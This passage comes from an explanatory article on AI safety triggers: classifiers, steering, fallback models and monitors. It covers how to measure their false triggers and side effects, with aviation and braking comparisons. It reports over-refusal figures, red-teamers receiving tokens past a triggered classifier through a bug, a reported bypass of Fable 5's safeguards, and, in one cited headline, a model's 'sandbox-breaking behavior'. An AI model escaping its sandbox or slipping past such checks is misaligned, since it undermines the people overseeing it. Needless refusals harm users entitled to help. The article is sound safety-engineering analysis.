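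When GOAL trains on such a prompt with a helpful answer, it removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies in the refusal subspace:

$$\tilde g = g - Pg$$

$P$ projects onto the subspace. If refusal lies along the first of two directions, a gradient of $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$. GOAL leaves the gradients of harmful examples unchanged, so they can still affect responses to harmless prompts. Its second component separates the activations of harmful prompts from those of prompts that only sound harmful. In Llama 2, the two groups were distinguishable at layer 13 but overlapped more in later layers.

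Chen and colleagues trained models with GOAL on 500 examples, 100 of them harmless prompts that sound harmful. Llama 2 7B answered 26.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts before training and 77.0% after. Ordinary training on a similar mix of examples reached 66.0%, so most of the gain came from the data. For Gemma 7B, ordinary training lowered the share from 62.3% to 58.1%, while GOAL raised it to 70.1%. Safety scores stayed about the same or improved, and no score on the four general knowledge and reasoning tests fell by more than 0.7 percentage points.

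These results aren't directly comparable with Xue and colleagues' results for Llama 3, because Chen and colleagues started from models that already had safety training. Both remedies change the weights again, so developers have to retest normal behavior each time, whereas retuning a separate classifier doesn't change the model.

### What to do after the trigger fires

A separate classifier also lets developers choose the intervention independently of the trigger.

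| Action | What a user gets after a false trigger | What a user gets after a correct firing |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse before replying | no answer | no answer |
| Stop midway | part of an answer | the part already shown |
| Hand over to another model | that model's answer | whatever that model will provide |
| Flag for review | the full answer | the full answer |

A refusal before the reply begins reveals nothing, but it can be based only on the prompt. Stopping partway through allows the reply so far to be used as evidence too, but the output then has to stop immediately. Sharma and colleagues found a bug that had let some red-teamers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered. Software that depends on the reply also has to handle the interruption. In a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, developers pay for the tokens up to the refusal, and the sample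 code then resets the conversation.

Handing a request to a second model works like a Simplex switch, with the second model as the backup. For example, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how Claude Fable 5 passes some biology requests to a model with less biological ability. When a trigger is false, the user loses only the difference in quality between the two models' answers, so a designer can accept more false triggers. Safety depends on the backup being unable or unwilling to give harmful help. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers can usually get an answer to a blocked request by sending it to another Claude model.

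Developers also need to know whether a refusal came from a classifier or from the model itself, because the fixes differ. According to Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide*, both produce the same stop signal, but a category field identifies which classifier caused a block.

Flagging a conversation for review leaves the reply unchanged, but a false trigger may lead someone to read a private conversation. Flagging can't prevent harm from a single answer. It is more useful against projects that need many answers, such as the weapons work that Sharma and colleagues want to prevent, because a reviewer may be able to close the account before the user has all the steps.

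## Measuring what else changed

A mechanism with a pass-through branch can still change behavior that nobody meant it to change. The branch may contain a bug, the trigger may fire on harmless requests, or the extra computation may slow the system down. Developers can look for such collateral change in five steps:

1. Log the trigger's verdict separately from the output.
2. Replay the same inputs with and without the mechanism.
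3. Where the trigger stayed silent, check that the outputs are identical. Where it fired, check whether the intervention was needed.
4. Run the trigger on real traffic without letting it act.
5. Test inputs close to the boundary between firing and staying silent.

### Separate records for the trigger and the output

If developers log only the output, they can't distinguish a trigger that stayed silent from one that fired without effect. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safety filter for AI agents, logs the decision, the rule behind it, the version of the policy, the delay and the final outcome for every interaction. With such a log and a replay, each input falls into one of four groups:

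| | Same output as without the mechanism | Different output |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger silent | expected | side effect or random variation |
| Trigger fired | intervention had no effect | check whether it was needed |

An intervention without effect is easy to overlook, because nothing visible goes wrong. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a monitor that reads an AI agent system's daily output and looks for errors that the system has turned into plausible text. In live mode, its verdicts are supposed to lower quality scores and alert a person. Before turning on live mode, Wu found that the monitor's launch program never loaded the setting that enabled this mode, so the monitor would have stayed in test mode indefinitely. According to the reports from the first live day, the verdicts affected the scores. But the program added the verdicts only after it had prepared the scoring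 request, so the scores were byte-for-byte the same as in test mode.

### Paired replay

In a *paired replay*, developers run each recorded input through the system twice, once with the mechanism and once without. Comparing the two outputs tests claim (a), that the mechanism leaves the output unchanged when the trigger doesn't fire. The system's design often guarantees this, so a mismatch in those cases usually points to a bug.

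When the mechanism fires, replaying the case without it shows what the model would otherwise have produced, and a reviewer can judge whether that output was acceptable. One replay may not be enough if the model samples its replies. If a prompt gets a harmful reply one time in ten, a single replay will probably look harmless, and the reviewer will record a false trigger. Even with 20 replays, there is a 12% chance that none will be harmful.

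A replay can compare only one reply at a time, because the user's next message depends on the reply before it. For an agent that sends emails or a controller that moves a machine, developers also have to simulate everything the actions affect. Any replay needs the original inputs, which may be private. *Persona Guardrail*, for example, keeps raw prompts and responses out of its routine metrics, so developers would have to store them separately for a replay.

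### Two unmodified runs can differ

Language models on a server can give different replies to the same prompt even when no safety mechanism is attached and the model always chooses the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times under these conditions and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

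The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two random runs would differ more than 92% of the time. A developer who ran this prompt once with a safety mechanism and once without it would almost certainly see a change and might blame the mechanism.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then builds on different text.

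In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on five models by changing only the other requests in the batch. With ordinary batching, pairs of runs produced the same text 52.59% of the time. In a separate set of 188 requests that called for a software tool, changing the batch altered the model's instruction to the tool in two cases, which could lead an agent to take a different action.

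Variation can also occur when a request runs alone. On one type of chip, Qi and colleagues got different texts from repeated runs of a single prompt. At the 280th token, one candidate's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, enough to put another candidate ahead. The variation disappeared when they switched off one software component.

A fixed random seed doesn't solve the problem. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls only the random draws, and that removing numerical variation requires changes to the server. The most direct fix is *batch-invariant* operations, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used them, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with these operations and 26 seconds without them.

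The cost can be much higher. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant operations can reduce the number of requests a server handles per second by up to 74%. Several newer methods are cheaper:

- BlockLock gives the request that developers want to reproduce a fixed position and width in the batch, whatever the other requests contain. One version added 0.5% to 0.8% to the processing time of ordinary batching.
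- *LLM-42* (2026) checks and, if necessary, regenerates only the replies that have to be reproducible. When one request in 11 needed this, the server generated tokens within 3% of its normal speed. Developers could therefore mix replays with ordinary traffic.

The two runs should also use the same hardware and software. BlockLock's guarantee applies only to a fixed batch size and configuration. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that replies can differ between types of chip, and presents a method that made one major part of the computation identical on three types. *Vosti* (2026) adds that both the arithmetic and the software that schedules requests have to be deterministic. A safety mechanism can also change replies indirectly, even if its trigger never fires. For example, if a classifier takes up memory on the model's chip,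 the server may use smaller batches, which may change some replies.

### Measuring against the baseline

Without reproducible inference, developers should first compare two unmodified runs. Suppose they replay 10,000 prompts on which the trigger stayed silent. Two unmodified runs differ on 1,200 of them, and an unmodified run differs from a protected one on 1,260. The gap of 60 could be due to chance, which typically produces a gap of about 46 if we treat the two comparisons as independent. The result is consistent with no effect, but also with an increase of 150 differing replies, or 1.5 percentage points. With reproducible inference, a single mismatch would have revealed a side effect.

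Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than comparing texts. Developers can feed the same text to both versions and record the probability of each next token, so that an early difference doesn't change everything after it. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much these probabilities vary between unmodified runs and found that the variation was negligible near 0 or 1 and largest between 0.2 and 0.8. The allowance for normal variation should therefore depend on the probability, since a shift that is unremarkable at 0.5 may be a sign of interference at 0.99.

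### Shadow deployment

A replay uses recorded inputs, which may be old or unrepresentative. In a *shadow deployment*, the trigger runs on current traffic and records its decisions, but the intervention is disabled. Anthropic's month-long test of its newer classifiers, described above, was a shadow deployment. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's staff and several AI providers, with a separate switch for enforcement. New controls run on real traffic without blocking anything until administrators understand their effect. A usage limit enforced from the start could immediately block people, because it would count their past usage.

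Measuring a trigger's firing rate on real traffic matters because the rate on a test set can predict it poorly. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two classifier systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's own traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. Part of the gap between these two rates may exist because the systems protected different models.

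A shadow deployment can quickly expose a faulty rule, as it did with Wu's monitor. On the first run, one rule flagged a repeated star-rating field as meaningless filler. About ten sources used this field, so the false alarm would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule the same day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without an alarm.

Before reading the shadow data, Wu wrote down the conditions for going live: no recurring false alarm left unfixed, either a confirmed detection or a clean period, and almost no overhead on days without alarms. Setting conditions in advance makes it harder for developers to interpret ambiguous data in favor of their own mechanism. The check also revealed that, for about two months, the monitor's own software tests had been writing invented failures into the real log about three times a day.

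The monitor raised no alarms in its 12 recorded days of live operation either. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, so with no alarms it is zero divided by zero, and Wu reported it as undefined rather than perfect.

Calculating error rates from shadow verdicts also requires labels. *Persona Guardrail* points out that neither the share of blocked requests nor the number of disagreements between an old and a new policy is a false-trigger rate. Someone has to judge whether the trigger should have fired in a sample of cases, including some where it didn't, to catch missed triggers.

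For a trigger that checks every step, the first firing in a run is the most informative. In live use, the intervention would have changed what came next, so later firings in the shadow log belong to a run that would not have happened. Control engineers can use a simulation to estimate what would have happened instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends this for learned policies that manage communication networks. The live controller ignores the policy's proposed actions, and a model predicts whether they would have been riskier than the controller's own. The trial continues until the comparison is stable across traffic patterns and link failures.

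### What zero changes in n trials supports

Suppose a developer checks $n$ independent cases and finds no unwanted change. If the true rate of change is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean trials, the developer can claim only that the rate is below about 0.1%. On a service with a million requests a day, a rate just under that limit would change almost 1,000 replies daily. If one of the 3,000 trials had shown a change, the limit would be about 0.16%. Wu's 26 clean days, treated as independent trials, are compatible with a false alarm on up to 11% of days.

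Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to consider how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Thoroughness matters in a replay too. If the check catches only 80% of unwanted changes, 3,000 trials with no detected changes support a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%.

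The trials also have to be independent. Ten messages from one conversation are often about the same subject, so 3,000 messages from 300 conversations may provide little more information than 300 independent trials, which would give a limit of 1%.

The limit for a particular group can be much weaker than the overall limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, also applies the rule to age and gender groups. If only 60 of the 3,000 prompts were about chemistry, the limit for chemistry prompts is 5%.

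The rule also assumes that the developer chose the mechanism's settings before the test. If the developer tries many settings, one may produce a clean result by luck. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which tests rules for deciding when to trust an image classifier, corrects for this. For one fixed rule, 59 cases without an error are enough to support an error rate below 5%. With 315 candidate rules, the same claim requires 171 cases without an error.

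Clean trials on one sample of inputs, however many are run, can't rule out changes on inputs unlike that sample. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives an extreme example with AI agents that classify network traffic. The method produces a set of possible labels and is designed to leave out the correct one at most 10% of the time. When the researchers calibrated it on one dataset and applied it to another, it left out the correct label for all 2,000 samples in all 12 tests. Some of the models still ranked the correct label first 77% to 78% of the time, but with less confidence than the calibrated threshold required. Trials therefore have to be repeated when users, languages or products change.

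"No significant change" is a weaker finding than "no change seen", because it can include a measured change. Sharma and colleagues measured a rise in refusals with the first Constitutional Classifiers, but it was not statistically significant. Their sample was too small to confirm a rise of that size, so it also can't rule out a somewhat larger one.

### Testing near the boundary with PatchBench

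Random traffic contains few inputs close to a trigger's boundary, where errors are most likely. Developers can find some of them by sorting a shadow log by trigger score and reviewing the cases just above and below the threshold. They can also write new ones by making small changes to an input that should trigger the mechanism.

In *PatchBench* (October 2026), Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues did this for activation steering. They began with 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak collections and kept 15,314 after manual filtering. Eight open-weight models responded to all of them, and the WildGuard classifier flagged 6,380 replies as both unsafe and answering the request. The researchers then had a language model rank these replies by harmfulness, reviewed the top 200 for each model by hand, and kept 50 per model, which gave 400 verified failures.

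A language model then wrote 29 neighbors for each failure used in the steering tests:

- 19 harmful variants, which paraphrase or translate the request or change its punctuation, capitalization or spelling
- 5 harmless prompts with the same structure
- 5 harmless prompts that reuse the harmful words

The *correction score* is the share of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its 19 variants) that the model refuses. The *preservation score* is the share of the 10 harmless neighbors that the model doesn't refuse. A model that refused everything would score 100 on correction and 0 on preservation.

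Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods on four of the models. CAST adds a refusal vector when a gate fires, and AlphaSteer computes a vector that should be close to zero for harmless prompts. AST adds the refusal vector to every prompt. AdaSteer adjusts two vectors for each prompt, one that steers toward refusal and one that counteracts refusal on harmless prompts. Each cell below gives the correction score, then the preservation score.

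| | No steering | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 92.5 / 94.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

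Every method made the models refuse many more harmful variants, but it also made them refuse more harmless neighbors. The next table compares the loss of preservation with the change in MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Each cell gives the two changes in that order, in percentage points.

| | AlphaSteer | AdaSteer | AST | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −4.4 / −4.88 | −14.2 / −2.50 | −31.8 / −20.81 | −16.2 / −3.44 |
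| Mistral 7B | −3.4 / −10.29 | −3.2 / −11.85 | −36.0 / −21.62 | −7.8 / −1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −23.3 / −2.50 | −31.8 / −5.81 | −49.3 / −6.20 | −26.3 / −0.07 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −4.0 / −10.20 | −12.1 / −4.00 | −70.4 / −17.20 | −22.0 / −0.52 |

CAST lowered Llama's MMLU score by only 0.07 points, but it lowered preservation by 26.3 points. A developer who checked only MMLU would miss that the model had begun to refuse about a quarter of the harmless neighbors it used to answer.

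AlphaSteer had the opposite problem on Mistral and Gemma, where preservation fell by at most 4 points but MMLU fell by more than 10. On Llama, its results looked more like CAST's. CAST probably lost less on MMLU because its gate fired on few exam questions, while AlphaSteer has no gate and can slightly alter the activations for any question.

On each of the four models, the method with the smallest MMLU loss was different from the one that preserved the most neighbors. Developers therefore need to test both close to the trigger's boundary and far from it.

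Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones also help identify what causes false triggers. On Llama, AlphaSteer mostly refused prompts that shared the structure of a harmful request, and refused few that shared only its words. CAST refused more of the prompts with a similar structure on Llama, but more of those with similar words on Gemma.

The ranking of methods may differ on other models. On the much larger Llama 4 Scout, AST and CAST both preserved about 95% of the harmless neighbors, while AlphaSteer preserved 74.8%. But AlphaSteer had the highest correction score there, 79.7, versus 62.5 for AST and 44.6 for CAST.

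PatchBench's scores have no error bars, and each is based on only 50 original failures per model. When GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large wrote the neighbors, CAST's preservation score on Llama fell from 70.8 to 60.6, although the average ranking of the methods stayed the same. WildGuard agreed with human reviewers on 92.6% of 202 replies. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly flagged them, so the true preservation scores are probably slightly lower than reported.

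The preservation score counts any answer that isn't a refusal as preserved, even if steering has made it worse, so it can miss unintended changes. The harmless prompts are designed to resemble harmful ones, so the score also doesn't measure how often the intervention would trigger by mistake for ordinary users.

### Effects that replay misses

An attached mechanism can change a system's behavior without changing any single output, most simply by adding delay. *Persona Guardrail* set a target of returning each verdict within 100 milliseconds. At least 90% of calls met this target at every load tested, but at 30 requests per second the slowest 1% took longer. At that load, an agent that makes 20 calls during a task would have about an 18% chance of at least one slow call, if the delays are independent. A replay on an idle server wouldn't reveal these delays. A shadow deployment can also hide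 them if the trigger runs alongside the reply, because users don't wait for the verdict until the mechanism is live.

People may also change their behavior once they know about a mechanism. A driver with automatic braking might follow other cars more closely. Replaying trips recorded before the driver had the system wouldn't reveal this change, because the recordings don't include the new habit. To measure it, developers could give the mechanism to a random half of users and compare both what the two groups do and how the system responds.

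Wu describes a deliberate version of this shift. The operators had spent part of a weekly review checking for known kinds of error. They handed that work to the monitor and now focus the review on new kinds. This division makes sense because, in an offline test, the monitor's fixed rules caught all six known examples but none of four new ones. If the operators had stopped reviewing altogether, the whole system could have become less safe even while the monitor passed every replay.

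A filter can also affect a controller that learns while the filter corrects it. In the earlier example of a vehicle approaching a wall, the filter reduced a command of 5 metres per second to 4 at a gap of 6 metres. If the learning program records its own command with the safe result, it may learn to treat 5 metres per second as safe at that gap, and could then depend on the filter.

An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab shows that even tiny mismatches of this kind can disrupt training, although it involved no safety filter. The researchers trained a language model on math problems by reinforcement learning, using one program to generate answers and another to update the model. The two programs computed slightly different probabilities because they did the arithmetic differently. Without a correction for this mismatch, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training went smoothly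 when the researchers corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs' results identical. A filter that replaces tokens or commands creates a similar mismatch, probably a larger one.

Engineers who train a controller behind a filter should record both the command the controller proposed and the command the filter sent. They can also test the controller in simulation at regular intervals during training, with the filter switched off. If the controller violates the safety limits more often in these tests as training continues, it is learning to rely on the filter.

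## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of false triggers

Most triggers compute a score and fire when it crosses a threshold. If engineers set the threshold so that a trigger fires more easily, it catches more harmful runs but also interrupts more acceptable ones. To reduce both missed harmful runs and false triggers, they need a better trigger, such as a retrained classifier or a more accurate sensor.

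### Choosing a threshold from costs

Let $p$ be the probability that a run is harmful, given everything the trigger has measured. Write $C_M$ for the cost of a missed trigger and $C_F$ for the cost of a false one. If the intervention reliably prevents the harm, staying silent costs $pC_M$ on average and firing costs $(1-p)C_F$. The trigger should therefore fire when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

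If a missed trigger is 9,999 times as harmful as a false one, the trigger should fire whenever $p$, the probability that the intervention is needed, is above 0.01%. This threshold can be right even if most of the firings are false.

Classifier scores are rarely accurate probabilities, so developers usually compare measured error rates at several thresholds. The invented figures below describe one classifier on a million exchanges, of which 10 are harmful.

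| Setting | Detection rate | False-trigger rate | Missed triggers | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires easily | 99% | 1% | 0.1 | 10,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 0.05% | 0.5 | 500 |
| Fires reluctantly | 80% | 0.005% | 2 | 50 |

Moving from the reluctant setting to the middle one prevents 1.5 missed triggers and adds 450 false ones, or 300 for each miss prevented. Moving from the middle setting to the easy one prevents only another 0.4 misses and adds 9,500 false triggers, or 23,750 for each miss prevented. The middle setting is the best of the three if a missed trigger is between 300 and 23,750 times as bad as a false one. That range is wide, so a rough estimate of this ratio is often enough.

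For some harms, even a rough estimate is hard to defend. Nobody knows how much harm to expect from one useful answer to someone building a biological weapon. Developers can instead fix one error rate in advance, as the calibrated token filters do with the share of safe answers they disturb. This avoids an argument about how bad each kind of error is, but any threshold still implies a ratio between the two. A developer who chose the easy setting in the table would be treating one missed trigger as at least 23,750 times as bad as a false one, and it's worth checking whether that ratio is plausible.

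### Ten harmful exchanges in a million

At the middle setting, the false-trigger rate is only 0.05%, about the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers flagged. Even so, the trigger fires correctly 9.5 times on average and falsely about 500 times, so fewer than 2% of its firings are correct. To make half of them correct, the developer would need a false-trigger rate of roughly one in 105,000.

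How much false triggers matter depends on what the system does when triggered. If it only gives the user a slightly weaker answer, 500 false triggers in a million may be acceptable. If it sends the conversation to a human reviewer, the reviewer has to read about 54 conversations to find one harmful exchange. If it closes accounts automatically, nearly all of them will belong to innocent users.

### False triggers over a long session

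False triggers add up over a session, as they do over the steps of a run. At 0.05% per exchange, the chance of at least one false trigger in 200 exchanges is

$$1 - 0.9995^{200} \approx 9.5\%$$

if the exchanges are independent. An AI agent that works on a task for hours can easily make 200 calls to a model. To keep the chance below 1% per session, the rate per exchange would have to be about 0.005%, ten times lower.

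But exchanges usually aren't independent, because a user tends to stay on one subject. Suppose the same average of 0.05% comes entirely from 1% of users, such as toxicologists, whose exchanges set off the trigger 5% of the time. In a session of 200 exchanges, each of these users gets about ten false triggers on average. Only about 1% of sessions contain a false trigger, compared with 9.5% under independence. The share of affected sessions can therefore be low even when the product barely works for some users. Developers should report the rate by subject and by user as well as on average.

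Repetition can also help with detection. If a harmful project needs five answers and the trigger catches each request 80% of the time, all five get through only 0.03% of the time, provided the misses are independent. A developer who mainly fears long projects could therefore accept a setting that triggers less often. However, misses cluster too, because an attacker who finds a wording that works will use it for the other requests.

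### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after false sensor readings triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the aircraft's nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

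MCAS acted only when the angle of attack was high, the flaps were up and a pilot was flying by hand. Airline pilots rarely encounter that combination, so MCAS did nothing on almost every flight. It nearly had the pass-through property as long as its sensor worked.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight. According to the 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610 by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the left sensor, installed the day before the crash, read about 21 degrees too high. Once the flaps were up, the false reading triggered MCAS. The pilots countered it with the trim switches on their control columns. This paused MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after they released the switches because the reading was still high. The cycle repeated more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

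Boeing argued that MCAS was a minor feature because the aircraft would rarely be in the flight condition meant to trigger it. The false-trigger rate depended instead on how often sensors fail, because a broken sensor can report a high angle of attack in an ordinary climb. The number of false triggers per flight hour was tiny when averaged over the fleet, but they were all concentrated on the flights with a faulty sensor, because the fault lasted for the whole flight.

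Each MCAS firing was also powerful and could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. Each new firing started from the tail's current position, so any movement the pilots hadn't undone added to the next one.

The pilots were the last safeguard, but they didn't know about MCAS. Boeing had asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, partly because it operated outside normal flight, and the agency agreed. The Indonesian report lists the missing guidance and the reliance on one sensor among the contributing factors. The omission had looked reasonable because MCAS would rarely act, but this also meant that pilots would have no experience of it from everyday flying. They therefore needed the manual and training more than they would have for a system they saw every week.

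In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) examined how Boeing had estimated the consequences of a false firing. Boeing had tested unwanted tail movements in a simulator, but it had not simulated the failed sensor that could cause them. In the real failure, the sensor's bad reading also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude, so the pilots had to diagnose the tail movement amid these other alarms. Boeing had underestimated $C_F$ because it tested the intervention without them.

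There was some earlier evidence of how much harm a false trigger could do. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's analysis assumed a response within about four seconds. The committee also published an FAA estimate from December 2018, after the first crash, that an unrepaired fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

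The repaired MCAS compares both sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees, according to the *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). It activates only once per high-angle event, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. The FAA also required new training. Most of these changes make a false trigger less likely after a single fault, and much less harmful if it happens, without changing the threshold.

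### Automatic emergency braking

A false trigger in automatic emergency braking is usually much milder. The car slows for a moment and surprises the driver. In the worst case, the car behind runs into it.

Real emergencies are rare here too. US police record roughly two million rear-end crashes a year over about three trillion miles of driving, or one per 1.5 million miles. If a system braked needlessly once every 100,000 miles, it would do so about 15 times for each rear-end crash that would otherwise occur. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would experience a false trigger about once every eight years, which many people would accept in return for the protection.

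The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic braking have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without them. NHTSA estimated in 2024 that its new automatic braking rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year.

The rule limits both kinds of error. One set of tests requires cars to brake for vehicles and pedestrians, and two more tests check for false activation. The first uses the steel plate described earlier. In the second, a car has to drive between two parked vehicles at 80 km/h without braking noticeably. A manufacturer therefore can't pass with a trigger that fires at everything. But NHTSA described these tests as a baseline when it proposed them, and shadows, overpasses, bends and reflections can cause false braking that neither test would reveal.

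The evidence from real roads consists mostly of complaints. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation after 278 complaints about needless braking in roughly 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs, and in April 2024 it expanded the investigation to about 3 million vehicles. The 278 complaints amount to about one per 6,100 vehicles. The true rate of needless braking is probably much higher, because few drivers report a single odd event to a government agency. But some complaints may describe braking for a real hazard that the driver hadn't seen.

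Carmakers don't yet have to comply with the US rule, and NHTSA's proposed two-year delay would give them more time to reduce false triggers. The delay would also postpone part of the rule's benefit, so the decision should also account for the harm from missed triggers.

### Claude Fable 5's visible fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, knowing that its trigger would fire too often. Classifiers check each request, and the system passes flagged ones to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. Fortune (2026) reported that a separate set of safeguards in the same model worked without notifying users.

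In its launch post, Anthropic reported that the classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and called them "stricter than would be ideal". That figure includes correct firings, so the share of sessions with a false trigger can be no higher. If sessions averaged 50 independent exchanges, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.1% of exchanges.

The average understated how often someone such as a biology student would see the fallback notice, because fallbacks clustered strongly by subject. Most requests to Fable 5 about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions, and that Vals AI, another testing firm, found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

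Anthropic had accepted these false triggers deliberately. It makes the classifiers fire on a band of requests that are probably harmless, called a "safety margin", and it made that band much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier release. With a large margin, a jailbreak also has to get further past the boundary to reach harmful requests, because the requests just past it are probably harmless.

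Anthropic justified blocking almost all biology, despite the false triggers, by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. That argument is reasonable for programmers, who got the model sooner, but biologists got little from the early release beyond a notice and answers from the older model.

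In August, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) described harmless requests that triggered the safeguards and sessions that stopped mid-task. Anthropic later tried to allow everyday uses such as interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms.

A new cybersecurity classifier briefly made false triggers more common during routine coding and debugging. The US government had restricted access to the model on June 12, after Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards, and Anthropic had suspended it for everyone. The model returned on July 1 with the new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

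By Anthropic's account, that tradeoff added little direct protection. In its tests, several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and every model could write the one demonstration of an attack. The missed trigger had therefore exposed nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. The new classifier may still have been worthwhile, because the suspension could otherwise have lasted longer.

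An Anthropic post published after the relaunch sorts cybersecurity work into four categories, which helps distinguish false triggers from intended ones. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and defenders do, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission). They should allow debugging, log analysis and installing patches, so any block there is a false trigger. Low-risk work that could serve either side, such as scanning public systems, falls in between. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked a large fraction as part of the safety margin.

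The table shows how the safeguards changed during 2026.

| Month | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June | Launch with broad classifiers | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| July | New cybersecurity classifier | More false triggers in routine coding |
| August | Rewritten rules for biology | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1, which may look for software flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
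| November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

These reductions have different causes. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and restricted content, described harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Better rules and training can reduce false triggers without letting more harmful content through.

The September figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes it partly to a decision to let the model look for software flaws, but not write attacks that exploit them. Some requests that had counted as risky became acceptable, so the number of interventions would have fallen even if the classifier had become no more accurate. The post also describes the change both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The two descriptions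 agree only if correct interventions fell by the same proportion.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the November figure and Anthropic's statement that the safeguards are as strong as before. To check that statement, outsiders would need the detection rates before and after the change, measured on the same harmful requests. A drop in blocked requests alone would not confirm it, since a looser threshold could equally cause one.

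The September 2026 version still fell back to an Opus model for requests about virology, toxicology, molecular design and penetration testing. Anthropic also advised against using Fable 5.1 for professional biology research.

False triggers also had a commercial cost. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). A developer who counts only blocked requests misses the harmless requests that users take to a competitor. If the competitor's safeguards are weaker, some of the protection is lost too.

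### Making a false trigger cheaper

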